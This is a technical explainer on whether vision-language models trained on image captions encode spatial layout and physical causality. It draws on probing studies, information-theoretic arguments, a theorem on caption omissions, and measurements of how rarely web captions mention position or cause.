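# Can models that learn from captions represent spatial layout and physical causality?

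## How models learn to see from captions and what counts as representing a property

A vision-language model, such as a chat assistant that accepts photographs, takes an image and a question and produces an answer in text. Most of these systems contain an image network that learned from pictures paired with written captions, often hundreds of millions of pairs from the web. Caption supervision means training an image model only through the text that accompanies the images. It works very well for learning the names of things. It is much less clear whether a model also learns where things are, or what would happen if somebody moved one, because people who write captions seldom mention either.

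A photograph of a cup standing to the left of a plate on a table might be captioned "breakfast". The caption omits nearly everything about the scene, including its spatial layout and physical causality. Spatial layout is the relative position, depth, orientation and arrangement of objects. In this scene, the cup is left of the plate, and the plate is nearer to the camera. Physical causality is what makes objects move, fall, collide or stay put, including what would happen if something changed. The table keeps the cup from falling, and a push from the left would drive the cup into the plate. A viewer can check the layout against the photograph but can't check the effect of a push, because the photograph only shows the scene without one.

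### One photograph, from pixels to answer

Suppose someone gives the photograph to LLaVA-1.5, a heavily studied open vision-language model, and asks which side of the plate the cup is on.

The photograph first enters the vision encoder, the network that turns an image into vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses the encoder from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. This version of the encoder takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels on a side. Each patch becomes a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers that mix information between them, so the vector for a patch on the cup's rim also carries some information about its surroundings. The encoder outputs a grid of patch features, one for each patch and each 1,024 numbers long.

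CLIP itself condenses the grid into one vector, the pooled embedding, and compares it with a vector that a separate text encoder computes from a caption. The inner product of the two vectors is CLIP's native score, and a higher score indicates that the caption fits the image better. No part of the pooled embedding is reserved for "top left" or "bottom right", so it retains position only if training favored encoding it.

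LLaVA-1.5 sends all 576 patch features, rather than the pooled embedding, through a projection layer (also called a connector), a small network that converts them into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. In the first LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), this layer was a single matrix multiplication, H = W·Z, where Z holds the patch features and H the converted vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses a two-layer network instead. *X-LLaVA* (2024), a bilingual successor, reports that one version converts a 576 × 1,024 grid into a 576 × 5,120 grid. The language model receives the 576 converted vectors along with the words of the question and generates an answer, such as "left", token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one).

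### Two ways to train on captions

CLIP's encoder got its weights from contrastive training. The training program draws a batch of N images with their N captions and computes the native score for every image with every caption, N² scores in all. It then adjusts both encoders so that each image scores highest with its own caption, and each caption with its own image. As a formula:

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}}}\right],\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{u_i\cdot v_j}{\tau}$$

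Here u_i is the pooled embedding of image i and v_j is the vector of caption j, both scaled to length 1. The temperature τ, learned along with the model's other parameters, sets how much small differences in score matter. The first term inside the bracket measures how well the model matches an image to its caption among N captions, and the second measures how well it matches a caption to its image among N images.

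Radford and colleagues trained on 400 million image-caption pairs in batches of 32,768. A model that guessed uniformly would have a loss of ln 32,768, about 10.4 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). To reduce that loss, the encoder has to distinguish the breakfast photograph from tens of thousands of others whose captions concern dogs, cars and wedding dresses, and recognising breakfast is enough to do this. An encoder could give this photograph and its mirror image exactly the same vector without increasing the loss on this pair, because the loss can reward only the information that image and caption share, known as their mutual information.

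The alternative is to predict the caption word by word from the image:

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1},\text{image})$$

Radford and colleagues tried caption prediction first but dropped it because it was inefficient. Their caption predictor learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard classification benchmark, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted the caption's words without their order. Switching that simpler model to the contrastive loss made it another four times more efficient. In *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) compared caption prediction with contrastive training, using matched data and compute. Caption prediction produced encoders that were about as good for classification and better for captioning and answering questions. *OpenVision 2* (2025) describes a family of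 encoders trained with the caption loss alone, so caption prediction remains a viable way to train encoders.

Learning to predict captions seems to make a model more sensitive to who is doing what to whom. In one part of the SugarCrepe benchmark, a model must choose between a true caption and one with two elements swapped. Tschannen and colleagues' captioner scored 84.0% on this part, while their contrastive model scored 63.2%. However, these scores compare whole systems, including the components that process text, so they do not show that the captioner's image encoder itself holds more information about relations.

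A model can also lower its loss on captions just by getting better at English. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) measures how much the image contributes by scoring the same text three times: with the real image, with the image's patches shuffled, and with a plain grey rectangle. For a small language model with a pretrained encoder in front, the loss on captions was 3.61 nats per token with the grey rectangle, 2.85 with shuffled patches and 2.12 with the real image. The arrangement of the picture therefore lowered the loss by 0.73 nats per token. This measure counts any use of arrangement, including reading a sign or recognising an object too big for one patch, so perhaps very little of the 0.73 concerns which side the cup is on. Without the pretrained encoder, and on document images, the loss fell by 0.83 nats over training, but the image never lowered it by more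 than 0.11, so nearly all of the improvement came from better modelling of language.

### Three senses of "represent"

The claim that a model "represents" the cup's position could mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the position is decodable, meaning that a separate classifier can predict it from the model's internal vectors. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe. They run photographs with the cup on either side through the frozen encoder and record an internal vector h for each. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is positive for "left" and negative for "right", and test the probe on new photographs.

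A probe's accuracy means little without the chance level, which is the score a classifier can get while ignoring the picture. If the cup is on the left in half the photographs and on the right in the other half, chance is 50%. If it is on the left in 80% of them, a classifier that always outputs "left" scores 80%. The review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists further controls. One is to probe a network with random weights, because a classifier can recover a surprising amount even from random features. Another is to train the probe on random labels, which it can fit only by memorising.

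Tests of the model's own choices need the same care. Tschannen and colleagues trained a caption model with no image input and gave it the relations test of ARO, another benchmark of true and altered captions. Because the altered captions were odd English, the model scored 86.2% without seeing the images, against 86.6% for their captioner that received them.

A stronger claim is that the model's own score can depend on the property. For example, if an image shows a cup to the left of a plate, CLIP's native score goes up for "a cup to the left of a plate" and down for "a cup to the right of a plate". The third claim, and the one most people care about, is that the model uses the property in its answers.

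Li, Koh and Du (2024) show how far apart these can come in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*. They used pairs of photographs that differ only in a spatial relation, such as a mug left or right of a plate, and counted a pair as correct only if the model matched both photographs to the right captions. Chance is 25%. CLIP's native score got 1.9% of the left/right pairs in one set. LLaVA-1.5 got 93.2%, with the same encoder and the same frozen weights. (They took LLaVA's choice from the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the figure shows the caption.)

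CLIP's accuracy was 49.0% on single photographs, close to chance, but only 1.9% on pairs. These figures imply that it preferred the same caption for both photographs in about 94% of pairs, so its score hardly depended on which side the mug was on. Yet the patch features must have encoded the side, because LLaVA's language model has no other access to the picture. When Li and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 to receive only the single summary vector that CLIP uses for its pooled embedding, pair accuracy was 8.7%, against 68.9% for a comparable version that received all the patch features.

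A probe can also decode a property that the model doesn't use when it answers. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports on vision-language models that do badly at simple geometry, such as judging whether two circles overlap. In two small open models, linear probes solved the circle task and a line-crossing task with at least 99.47% accuracy, both before and after the projection layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses. To show that a model uses a property, researchers have to intervene, for example by altering the internal vector along the direction that encodes "left" and checking whether the answer changes.

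### Why a wrong answer does not locate the fault

If LLaVA-1.5 answers "right" to the question about the cup, the encoder may have discarded the information about which side the cup was on. Or perhaps every step before the last one worked, and the language model just tends to answer "right".

A small counterexample in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), a study of text-only language models, carries over directly. Suppose a model computes two scores and answers with the higher one. Its score for "left" is always 0. Its score for "right" is −2 when the cup is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. The model always answers "left", so it fails on every photograph with the cup on the right, yet the second score shows exactly where the cup is. A behavioural test checks only the answers, so it cannot establish that the information was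 missing from the scores that produced them.

Success is more informative than failure. If the model's answers track which side the cup is on much more accurately than guesses made without the image, then the encoder preserved that information, the projection layer passed it on and the language model used it.

### Four places where a property can be lost

| Place | What goes wrong with the cup | Evidence that points there |
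| --- | --- | --- |
| Caption | "Breakfast" gives training no reason to keep the cup's side | Captions in the training data rarely state the relation, and an encoder trained on the same images without captions does better |
| Encoder | The patch features do not distinguish left from right | Probes stay at chance on every layer of the encoder |
| Projection layer | The patch features distinguish the sides, the converted vectors do not | A probe succeeds before the projection layer and fails after it |
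| Language model | The converted vectors distinguish the sides, the answer ignores them | A probe succeeds on the converted vectors while the answers stay at chance |

The caption and the encoder are harder to separate than they appear in the table. When captions omit a property, the encoder may lose it as a result, but this does not always happen. An encoder can keep information that was not needed to match any caption, as a by-product of recognising objects.

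Probe results also depend on which layer of the encoder is probed. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Perception Encoder* that a large contrastive encoder had its best features for spatial tasks in intermediate layers, so a probe on the last layer alone would have underestimated it. A failed linear probe shows only that a linear classifier could not find the property. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tracked the usual colour of objects shown in greyscale through several vision-language models. In two of them, the colour was hard to decode from the encoder but became easy again after the projection layer. A projection layer cannot restore information the encoder discarded, so the encoder's output must have contained the colour in a form that was harder to decode.

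*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about the language model. It compared the models' answers with probe results on six visual tasks. The models often answered at chance level, while probes at every layer did about as well as the vision encoder on its own. Fu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was in the language model.

Some recent systems have fewer places to inspect. Ge and colleagues point to production models, including Google's Gemma 4 12B, that have no separate encoder and feed pixel patches almost directly into the language model.

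### Why open models are the cleaner test

Besides captions, current commercial models learn from question-answer pairs, object coordinates, video, and reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. When such a model places the cup correctly, outsiders can't tell whether captions contributed. Open models with known training data are a cleaner test, though few learn from captions alone. In the first LLaVA, the projection layer learned from 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then the projection layer and language model learned from 158,000 instruction samples. GPT-4 wrote those samples without access to the images, using captions and the coordinates of boxes around the objects, and some of the questions are about relative position. The image encoder had learned only from captions and stayed frozen throughout.

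In the most closely controlled comparison, *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained two encoders with the same architecture on the same 10 million images. One used CLIP's method, which learns from captions, and the other used DINO, which learns without captions by relating different views of the same image. When used in LLaVA-1.5, the CLIP encoder scored 7.5 percentage points higher on questions that require reading text in the image. The two scored about the same on most other questions, and the DINO encoder did slightly better on some of the more purely visual ones.

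## A proof that what captions omit drops out of the representation

Training on captions rewards an encoder only for what helps it match or predict them. If captions never mention which side of the plate the cup is on, keeping that information doesn't help the encoder, so it seems likely to lose it. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this argument for an idealised form of training in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*. But Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck* that the ordinary contrastive loss doesn't force an encoder to discard what captions omit. When they left a property out of the training text, their image encoders often kept some information about it.

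### What a rare mention is worth

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let L be the side the cup is on, and suppose left and right are equally likely. The uncertainty about L, its entropy, is then

$$H(L)=-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12=1\text{ bit}$$

The mutual information between L and the caption C is this uncertainty minus whatever remains, on average, after reading the caption:

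$$I(L;C)=H(L)-H(L\mid C)$$

A caption like "a cup to the left of a plate" removes all the uncertainty. "Breakfast" removes none. If a caption includes the side with probability p, and otherwise contains no hint of it, the uncertainty that remains is p × 0 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p, so

$$I(L;C)=1-(1-p)=p\text{ bits}$$

If p = 0.001, which is about the rate of spatial language that researchers have measured in caption data, the caption carries 0.001 bit on average about which side the cup is on. The image carries the full bit because it shows the cup's position.

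This figure limits what an encoder can gain by keeping L. Suppose the encoder already captures everything else in the picture that bears on the caption, and the cup's side is independent of all that. Adding the side can then lower the average loss by at most 0.001 bit per pair. The same limit applies to predicting the caption's words and to picking the right caption out of a batch. With CLIP's batch size, a model that starts by guessing can lower its loss by 15 bits in total, so the cup's side accounts for at most 1/15,000 of the possible improvement.

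That incentive is very weak but not zero. At the same rate, CLIP's 400 million pairs would include 400,000 captions that give the side something is on. The calculation can't show whether training captures this information or misses it because other gains are much larger.

### What the calculation does not limit

The data processing inequality is the other tool needed here. If a network computes Z from the image X, and has no other access to L, then

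$$I(L;Z)\le I(L;X)$$

Processing can lose information about L or rearrange it, but it can't create any. For LLaVA-1.5 the inequality applies at every step:

$$I(L;\text{answer})\le I(L;\text{converted vectors})\le I(L;\text{patch features})\le I(L;\text{image})=1\text{ bit}$$

This is why a projection layer can't restore something the encoder discarded.

The features of an encoder trained on captions can hold anything from zero to one bit about L, the cup's side, even though the caption carries only 0.001 bit about it. The inequality doesn't limit the features to what the caption carries, because the encoder computes them from the photograph, and the captions affect only the weights it uses to do so. An encoder that just copied the pixels would hold the whole bit, even though training wouldn't reward it for this, and even a network with random weights often preserves a lot of information.

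So if p is low, training does little to encourage a representation of the cup's side. To conclude that the representation is missing, we also need a reason why training would remove it.

Comparing the total size of captions and images doesn't supply that reason either. In *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision*, Gong and Gong (2026) estimate that a thirty-word caption carries about 100 nats under a small language model, while their compressed code for an image of 256 by 256 pixels takes about 2,500. Longer captions narrow the difference somewhat (their 180-word descriptions averaged 525 nats), but a code that aimed to reproduce the image faithfully would need several times more than 2,500.

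The caption clearly leaves out most of the image, but the missing 2,400 nats could consist entirely of wood grain and crumbs. Which side the cup is on takes only 0.69 nats, and a hundred nats could hold more than a hundred facts of that size.

How a code is trained also affects what it keeps. Gong and Gong prove this with an artificial image made of two independent numbers, A and B, where A varies far more than B. The caption states only whether B is positive. An ordered code that minimises pixel error at every length can use its entire first half for A, and that half contains no information about the caption, even though the caption is just one bit. They saw a milder version of this in trained codes for real images, where the first quarter of a code ordered by pixel error kept 0.68 nats of caption information per caption token, compared with 1.97 for a code ordered by language.

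### The theorem

Cai and colleagues start with a model of how images and captions are produced. A scene is described by semantic variables, such as shape, colour and size. The image depends on all of these and on image-specific variation, such as camera noise. They assume that the value of every semantic variable can be recovered exactly from the image.

The caption starts from the same list of variables, but two kinds of bias can affect it. Selection bias means that captions leave some variables out. Perturbation bias means that captions include a variable but sometimes get it wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the captions cover shape and colour but not size, and the colour is unreliable, so a large black cat might get the caption "A cat that is red color", which gets only the shape right. Selection bias is the relevant problem for the cup.

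The two encoders, f_x for images and f_t for text, then minimise this objective:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_x(x)-f_t(t)\rVert-\tfrac12\left[H(f_x(x))+H(f_t(t))\right]$$

The first term is the average distance between an image's vector and its caption's vector. The second term rewards the encoders for spreading their vectors evenly over the space, here a cube with sides from 0 to 1. This second term stands in for the way contrastive training pushes mismatched pairs apart.

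Let n be the number of variables that captions always include and never get wrong, and let each encoder output exactly n numbers. Theorem 4.1 states that if the encoders reach the lowest possible value of this objective, the image's vector depends only on those n variables. It also states that a small change to any of these variables changes the vector, except at a negligible set of points.

The core of the proof is short, and the cup is enough to follow it:

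1. The lowest possible value of the objective is zero. Entropy on this cube is never above zero, and it equals zero only when the vectors fill the cube evenly. Encoders that read off the n reliable variables and rescale them to be evenly spread reach this minimum.
2. Any other encoders that reach zero must therefore give each image exactly the same vector as its caption.
3. Now take the breakfast photograph and a second version with the cup on the other side of the plate. Since captions never include the side, the same caption could come with either photograph. That caption has one vector, so both photographs must have it too, and the vector can't depend on the cup's side.
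4. Variables that captions sometimes get wrong drop out for a similar reason. One photograph could come with a correct caption or a mistaken one, and both captions would need the photograph's vector.
5. That leaves n variables to fill an n-dimensional cube evenly, which would be impossible if the encoder had collapsed any of them.

The proof assumes that the variables are continuous and that every combination in the allowed range has some chance of occurring. It also assumes that the encoders are smooth, and flexible enough to reach the minimum. The variables can depend on each other in any way, which is more realistic than the independence that many earlier results of this kind require. An earlier version of the paper made a stronger claim about what the encoders keep. The revised version includes a counterexample in which quite different scenes share a vector even at the minimum, so it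 guarantees only local recovery. This doesn't affect the argument about what the encoders lose.

More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the theorem assumes unlimited data. A billion more photographs of breakfasts, with captions that omit which side the cup is on, would leave step 3 unchanged. The result would change only if the captions covered more.

The treatment of mistakes shows how idealised the proof is. In the theorem, a variable that captions get wrong one time in a thousand drops out as completely as one they get wrong nine times in ten, because both make a perfect match impossible. Step 3 depends on perfect matches, but real training evidently tolerates imperfect ones, since CLIP learned the names of things from web captions that often mislabel them.

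### Testing it on images

Cai and colleagues first tested the result in a simulation with ten semantic variables. Random invertible networks turned these variables, plus some variation specific to each modality, into artificial "images" and "texts". They trained encoders with a contrastive loss rather than the idealised objective, then trained a small network to recover each variable from the encoders' output. They scored the predictions with R², the share of a variable's variance that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

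When the ten variables were independent, R² was close to 1 for the variables that the texts included and close to 0 for those they omitted. When the variables were correlated, some of the omitted ones became partly predictable. In one test, the texts omitted two variables and often had wrong values for another two. R² for these four was at most 0.01 when the variables were independent, but between 0.53 and 0.68 when they were correlated.

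The theorem shows only that the vector doesn't depend directly on an omitted variable. A probe may still be able to guess that variable from the ones that remain. Suppose one café always serves the cup on the left, and captions name the café. A probe could then predict the cup's side from a vector that stores only the café's name.

The next test used MPI3D-Complex, a set of 460,800 small photographs of objects in which seven factors vary independently, with captions generated from templates. Factors that the captions omitted were hard to recover from the encoders, while those they included were generally easy to recover. Two of the seven factors are the object's horizontal and vertical position, but Cai and colleagues treated these as image-specific and never put them in a caption, so this experiment can't show whether including position would have made a difference.

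One test used Causal3DIdent, a dataset of computer-rendered images, each showing an object such as a teapot or a dragon in one of nine positions. In some versions of the experiment the captions gave only the object's shape, and in others they also gave its position, in words like "left" and "top". With shape-only captions, a probe on the image encoder could recover only the shape. When the captions also gave the position accurately, the probe could recover both. The images were the same each time, so the difference came from the captions.

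Causal3DIdent also has a built-in example of the café effect. The object's hue depends partly on its position, and horizontal position alone accounts for 40% of the variance in hue. When captions included shape and horizontal position but left out colour, the object's colour was still partly predictable.

These are small encoders trained from scratch on pictures of a single object. But with a practical contrastive loss and real image networks, leaving position out of the captions did remove it from their representations.

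### Why a contrastive loss can leave the cup's side in place

Almudévar and colleagues divide the information in an image into two parts. One is the information it shares with its caption, Y. The other is everything that appears only in the image, N. A representation Z is sufficient if it keeps all of the shared part:

$$I(Z;Y)=I(X;Y)$$

It is minimal if it keeps none of the rest:

$$I(Z;N)=0$$

The ideal encoder in Cai and colleagues' theorem is minimal in this sense when the omitted variables are independent of the others. The question is whether ordinary contrastive training produces such an encoder.

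Contrastive training does push towards sufficiency. With N pairs in a batch (a different N from the one above), the loss sets a floor under the mutual information between the image vectors and the text vectors:

$$I(Z_{\text{image}};Z_{\text{text}})\ge\ln N_{\text{batch}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}$$

Lowering the loss raises this lower bound. But the inequality does not limit how much image-only information the vectors contain, and no term in the loss penalises that information.

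A small calculation shows that such information can cost CLIP nothing at all. Take a trained model with image vectors u and text vectors v, all of length 1. Add one extra coordinate to every vector. In the image vectors, set it to +ε when the cup is on the left and −ε when it is on the right, and shrink the other coordinates to keep the length at 1. In the text vectors, set it to 0. The new scores are

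$$\left(\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,u,\ \pm\varepsilon\right)\cdot(v,\,0)=\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;u\cdot v$$

Every inner product shrinks by the same factor, about 0.87 when ε = 0.5. Multiplying CLIP's learned temperature by that factor restores every score exactly, so the loss is unchanged. CLIP's score doesn't depend on the cup's side, but a linear probe could now read the side perfectly from the last coordinate.

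The theorem's objective would penalise this arrangement, because its first term measures the distance between an image's vector and its caption's, and the extra coordinate keeps them at least ε apart. Both results can therefore be right, because the idealised objective removes whatever the caption can't match, but CLIP's loss can leave it in the representation.

An encoder may still discard information that the loss allows it to keep. Almudévar and colleagues tested this on three datasets of simple images, dSprites, MPI3D and Shapes3D. They trained the image encoder against a list of the image's factors instead of a caption, with one factor withheld. They then measured the percentage of the uncertainty about the withheld factor that a linear classifier could remove using the encoder's output. The table gives these percentages first for a convolutional network and then for a small vision transformer,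 which processes an image in patches, as CLIP's encoder in LLaVA-1.5 does.

| Withheld factor | dSprites | MPI3D | Shapes3D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location | 16.1 / 2.8 | 12.4 / 2.8 | 8.5 / 1.1 |
| Shape | 77.1 / 64.9 | 10.3 / 7.0 | 8.7 / 8.7 |
| Size | 66.3 / 30.7 | 37.8 / 20.8 | 7.2 / 6.9 |
| Object colour | – | 68.8 / 63.5 | 54.1 / 53.5 |

(In Shapes3D, "location" is really orientation.)

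If contrastive training removed everything that the text side lacked, all of these figures would be near zero. Object colour clearly survived, but location mostly didn't, especially in the vision transformer, where at most 2.8% remained readable. So the two papers' results on position are fairly close, although their arguments are opposed. A linear classifier gives only a lower limit, though, because the representation could contain more information about location in a form the classifier couldn't use.

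### What explains the remaining difference

Correlation can't explain why the colour stayed in the representation, because the factors in these datasets vary independently. Correlation matters much more in real photographs, where nearly everything is correlated with something people mention.

The temperature probably affects how much is removed. When Almudévar and colleagues held it fixed at different values, higher temperatures removed more of the withheld factors. In their main experiment, it started at 0.07 and could change during training, as CLIP's does. Cai and colleagues set it to 1.0 in their image experiments, which would favour removal. Deeper encoders also tended to remove more.

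Almudévar and colleagues also added a penalty on the squared distance between an image's vector and its partner's, which is close to the first term of the theorem's objective. With the temperature fixed at 0.01, stronger penalties removed more of the withheld factors, along with some of the shared information. When the temperature was learned, it fell as the penalty increased, and the encoders kept more of the withheld factors, reaching about the same amount at the strongest penalties as with no penalty. In the calculation above, lowering the temperature also allows the extra coordinate to be kept without increasing the loss.

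Another difference is the size of the output. The theorem requires exactly as many outputs as there are reliable variables. With more outputs, vectors that match perfectly would cover only a lower-dimensional surface inside the cube. Their entropy would be minus infinity, so perfect matching would be the worst possible solution and the proof would no longer apply. CLIP's pooled embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and its designers didn't choose that number to match the number of variables that captions reliably mention.

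In small tests, however, spare outputs made little difference on their own. Cai and colleagues ran their simulation with five outputs and texts that covered only three variables. R² for the omitted variables stayed at or below 0.04 when the variables were independent, and ranged from about 0.1 to 0.4 when they were correlated. Because the simulation had only two spare outputs, it is weak evidence about an embedding the size of CLIP's.

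The most important limit for vision-language models is that the theorem covers only the vector that training compares with the caption, which in CLIP is the pooled embedding. LLaVA-1.5 instead receives patch features from earlier in the network. By the data processing inequality, these contain at least as much information about the cup's side as any vector computed from them. They could fully determine which side the cup is on even if the pooled embedding satisfied the theorem perfectly. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that, on pairs of photographs, CLIP's native score almost never tracked left and right but LLaVA-1.5 usually did.

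### When captions omit something only some of the time

The theorem covers variables that captions never include, so p = 0 in the earlier calculation. Captions occasionally include the cup's side, so its p is small but positive. Cai and colleagues list such random omissions as an open problem.

*Two Effects, One Trigger*, by Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), provides earlier experimental evidence about this case. They use the term "information imbalance" for cases where an image contains more information than its caption. An image encoder doesn't receive the caption, so it does best by mainly representing the details that captions most often include. Schrodi and colleagues suggest that it represents less likely details on a smaller scale or in fewer dimensions, so that leaving them out of the caption does little harm. This effect is weaker than the total loss in the theorem.

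To test the idea, the researchers built a dataset of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness, swelling and fractures. A full caption listed the digit and all of its attributes. When they removed attributes from the captions without changing the images, the models became less accurate and more biased towards the digit itself, and the image and text vectors moved further apart. In a second experiment, every caption included one fixed factor and one of the others picked at random. Each model became biased towards the factor its captions always included, whether that was the digit, the colour or the thickness. The bias was larger in the image encoder than in the text encoder.

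The relevant measure is how often people mention a property when it is present in the picture. Schrodi and colleagues checked this against LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images. Its captions contain attribute words more often than object words, but models trained on such data still favour objects, so overall word frequency can't explain the preference. Spatial relations should score very low on this measure, because almost every photograph with two objects has one to the left of, above or in front of the other, and hardly anyone mentions it.

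Schrodi and colleagues also trained CLIP models on CC12M, a set of about 12 million web images, using the full captions, half of each caption or a quarter. Cutting the captions again pushed the image and text vectors apart. The models trained on full and half captions had very similar validation losses, but the one trained on full captions was clearly better at retrieving the right caption for an image. Models with similar losses can therefore differ in what they have learned. These experiments measured bias and accuracy, but none of them varied the position of objects or tested whether an omitted property had disappeared from the encoder.

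A different training objective could make much better use of rare mentions. In *SmartCLIP*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) consider a photograph of a teddy bear with several captions. One mentions the bear and a pen, and another mentions the bear and a chair. They argue that ordinary contrastive training may lose both the pen and the chair, because it pulls the whole image vector toward each caption and only the bear appears in both.

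Their method adds a small network that reads the caption and selects which parts of the image vector to compare with it. A caption about the pen then does not constrain the part of the vector that represents the chair. Xie and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, this objective recovers everything that any of the captions mention. The main condition is that each property still takes its full range of values under every pattern of mention and omission, so the captions that give the cup's side would have to include cups on both sides. The proof sets no minimum frequency for this, and with unlimited data even one such caption in a thousand would be enough.

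## What people leave out when they describe pictures

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B state a spatial relation visible in the picture. They attribute this to reporting bias, the gap between what is true of a scene and what people bother to say about it. Someone who posts a photograph from a stadium writes "at the game today!", not that 37 people are standing behind a field. If they are right, a larger collection of captions will have the same gaps, because it comes from people with the same habits.

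### Why captions skip the obvious

The philosopher Grice set out the theory behind this in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He described conversation as a cooperative effort in which each speaker contributes what the shared purpose requires. He sorted the rules speakers normally follow, which he called maxims, under four headings. Quantity means giving as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Quality means saying only what you believe and have evidence for. Relation means being relevant. Manner means being clear, brief and orderly.

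Kamath and colleagues apply Grice's maxims to a picture of a cat and a dog. Most people would write "a cat and a dog", even though "a cat left of a dog" may be accurate. The position is more than a reader needs (Quantity). It is also ambiguous, because "left" could mean the viewer's left or the dog's (Manner). Grice observed that people who are told more than they need may look for a point in the extra detail, so mentioning the position could also mislead them.

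Their other example is a photograph of a boy throwing a ball. The words "and after, the ball will fall" would give a model some physics to learn from, but people are unlikely to write them. Readers already know that balls fall (Quantity), and the photograph doesn't show this one falling, so the writer has no direct evidence (Quality). This second reason applies only to physical outcomes, because the cat's location is visible in the picture.

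People also tend to locate the smaller, more movable thing by reference to the larger one, so "a poster above a bed" is more likely than "a bed under a poster". When two things are about equally large and movable, like a cup and a plate, people avoid spatial language unless they have a special reason to use it, which is usually a question. If a friend asks where the cup is, "left of the plate" is what Quantity requires. Someone writing a web caption isn't answering a particular question and often doesn't know who will read it.

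### How often captions mention position, time and cause

To check these predictions, Kamath and colleagues searched four collections of training text for the spatial phrases "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of", and the temporal words "before" and "after". They read 100 matches of each type in each collection and discarded those that didn't describe the picture, such as "jeans under $25". In LAION-2B, 0.3% of captions contained a spatial phrase, and they kept about a third of the matches they read, which gives the estimate of 0.1%.

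| Training text | Spatial: matched | Spatial: after checking | Temporal: matched | Temporal: after checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-2B (web captions) | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| COCO (captions by crowd workers) | 3.7% | 3.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 5.8% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Molmo (an open vision-language model) | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

By comparison, the single word "black" appears in 3.2% of LAION-2B's captions.

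The estimates cover only a few phrases. The search left out "on", because web captions mostly use it in phrases like "on sale", and it would also miss "behind", "next to" and "on the left". An earlier study, *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023), found common spatial prepositions in 0.2% of LAION-2B's captions and the word "background" in 0.84%, though often in phrases like "on a red background". So more than 0.1% of the collection's captions contain spatial language, but little of it would help a model tell left from right.

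The text with higher rates also has problems. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text, and the hand check found descriptions that said "left of" where the picture showed "right of". COCO's organisers told annotators not to describe possible past or future events, which helps explain why temporal language is rarest in COCO.

The temporal count is only a rough guide to physical causality, since it treats a caption like "before a game" the same as one about a falling ball. In *What's Missing in Vision-Language Models?*, Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) searched instead for causal wording such as "because", "lead to" and "result in". They found it in 4,026 of about 5.2 million captions (0.08%) from LAION-400M, a smaller web collection, and in 53 of 415,795 COCO captions (0.01%). Some of those matches won't describe a cause in the picture, so the true rates are probably lower.

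Weng and colleagues also tested whether models can distinguish cause from effect. For a photograph of a woman with an umbrella, a model had to pick "The woman's holding an umbrella is caused by the rain" over the reverse. A large version of CLIP chose correctly 50.7% of the time and LLaVA-1.5 53.2%. Chance is 50%, and people scored about 99%.

However, this test is at least as much about language as about pictures. Rain leads people to open umbrellas whatever the photograph shows, so a reader could answer without looking at it. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP with extra training on word order, scored about 60% to 70% when the correct caption put the effect first, with phrases like "is caused by", but only 26% to 39% when it put the cause first, with phrases like "lead to". A model that favoured captions with the effect first, regardless of what the connecting phrase meant, would produce this pattern.

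### Twenty-five times more captions

If rarity were the only problem, a bigger collection might solve it by supplying more spatial captions. Kamath and colleagues tested this on 32 versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION. The versions differ in network size, number of captioned images (80 million, 400 million or 2 billion) and number of examples processed during training (3, 13 or 34 billion). If 0.1% of captions are spatial, the smallest collection would contain about 80,000 of them and the largest about two million.

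The spatial test pairs each photograph of two household objects with four captions that differ only in the relation (on, under, left of or right of), so guessing would score 25% on average. Five OpenCLIP models of different sizes scored between 26.0% and 30.6%, and the larger models did no better overall than the smaller ones. With 412 photographs, luck alone typically moves a score by about two points, so even the best model did only slightly better than guessing.

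As OpenCLIP models grow, their error on ImageNet falls steeply. Their error didn't fall on the spatial test or on a test of whether a picture shows the time before or after an event. Their counting improved, but on the observed trend they would need several orders of magnitude more computation to match people.

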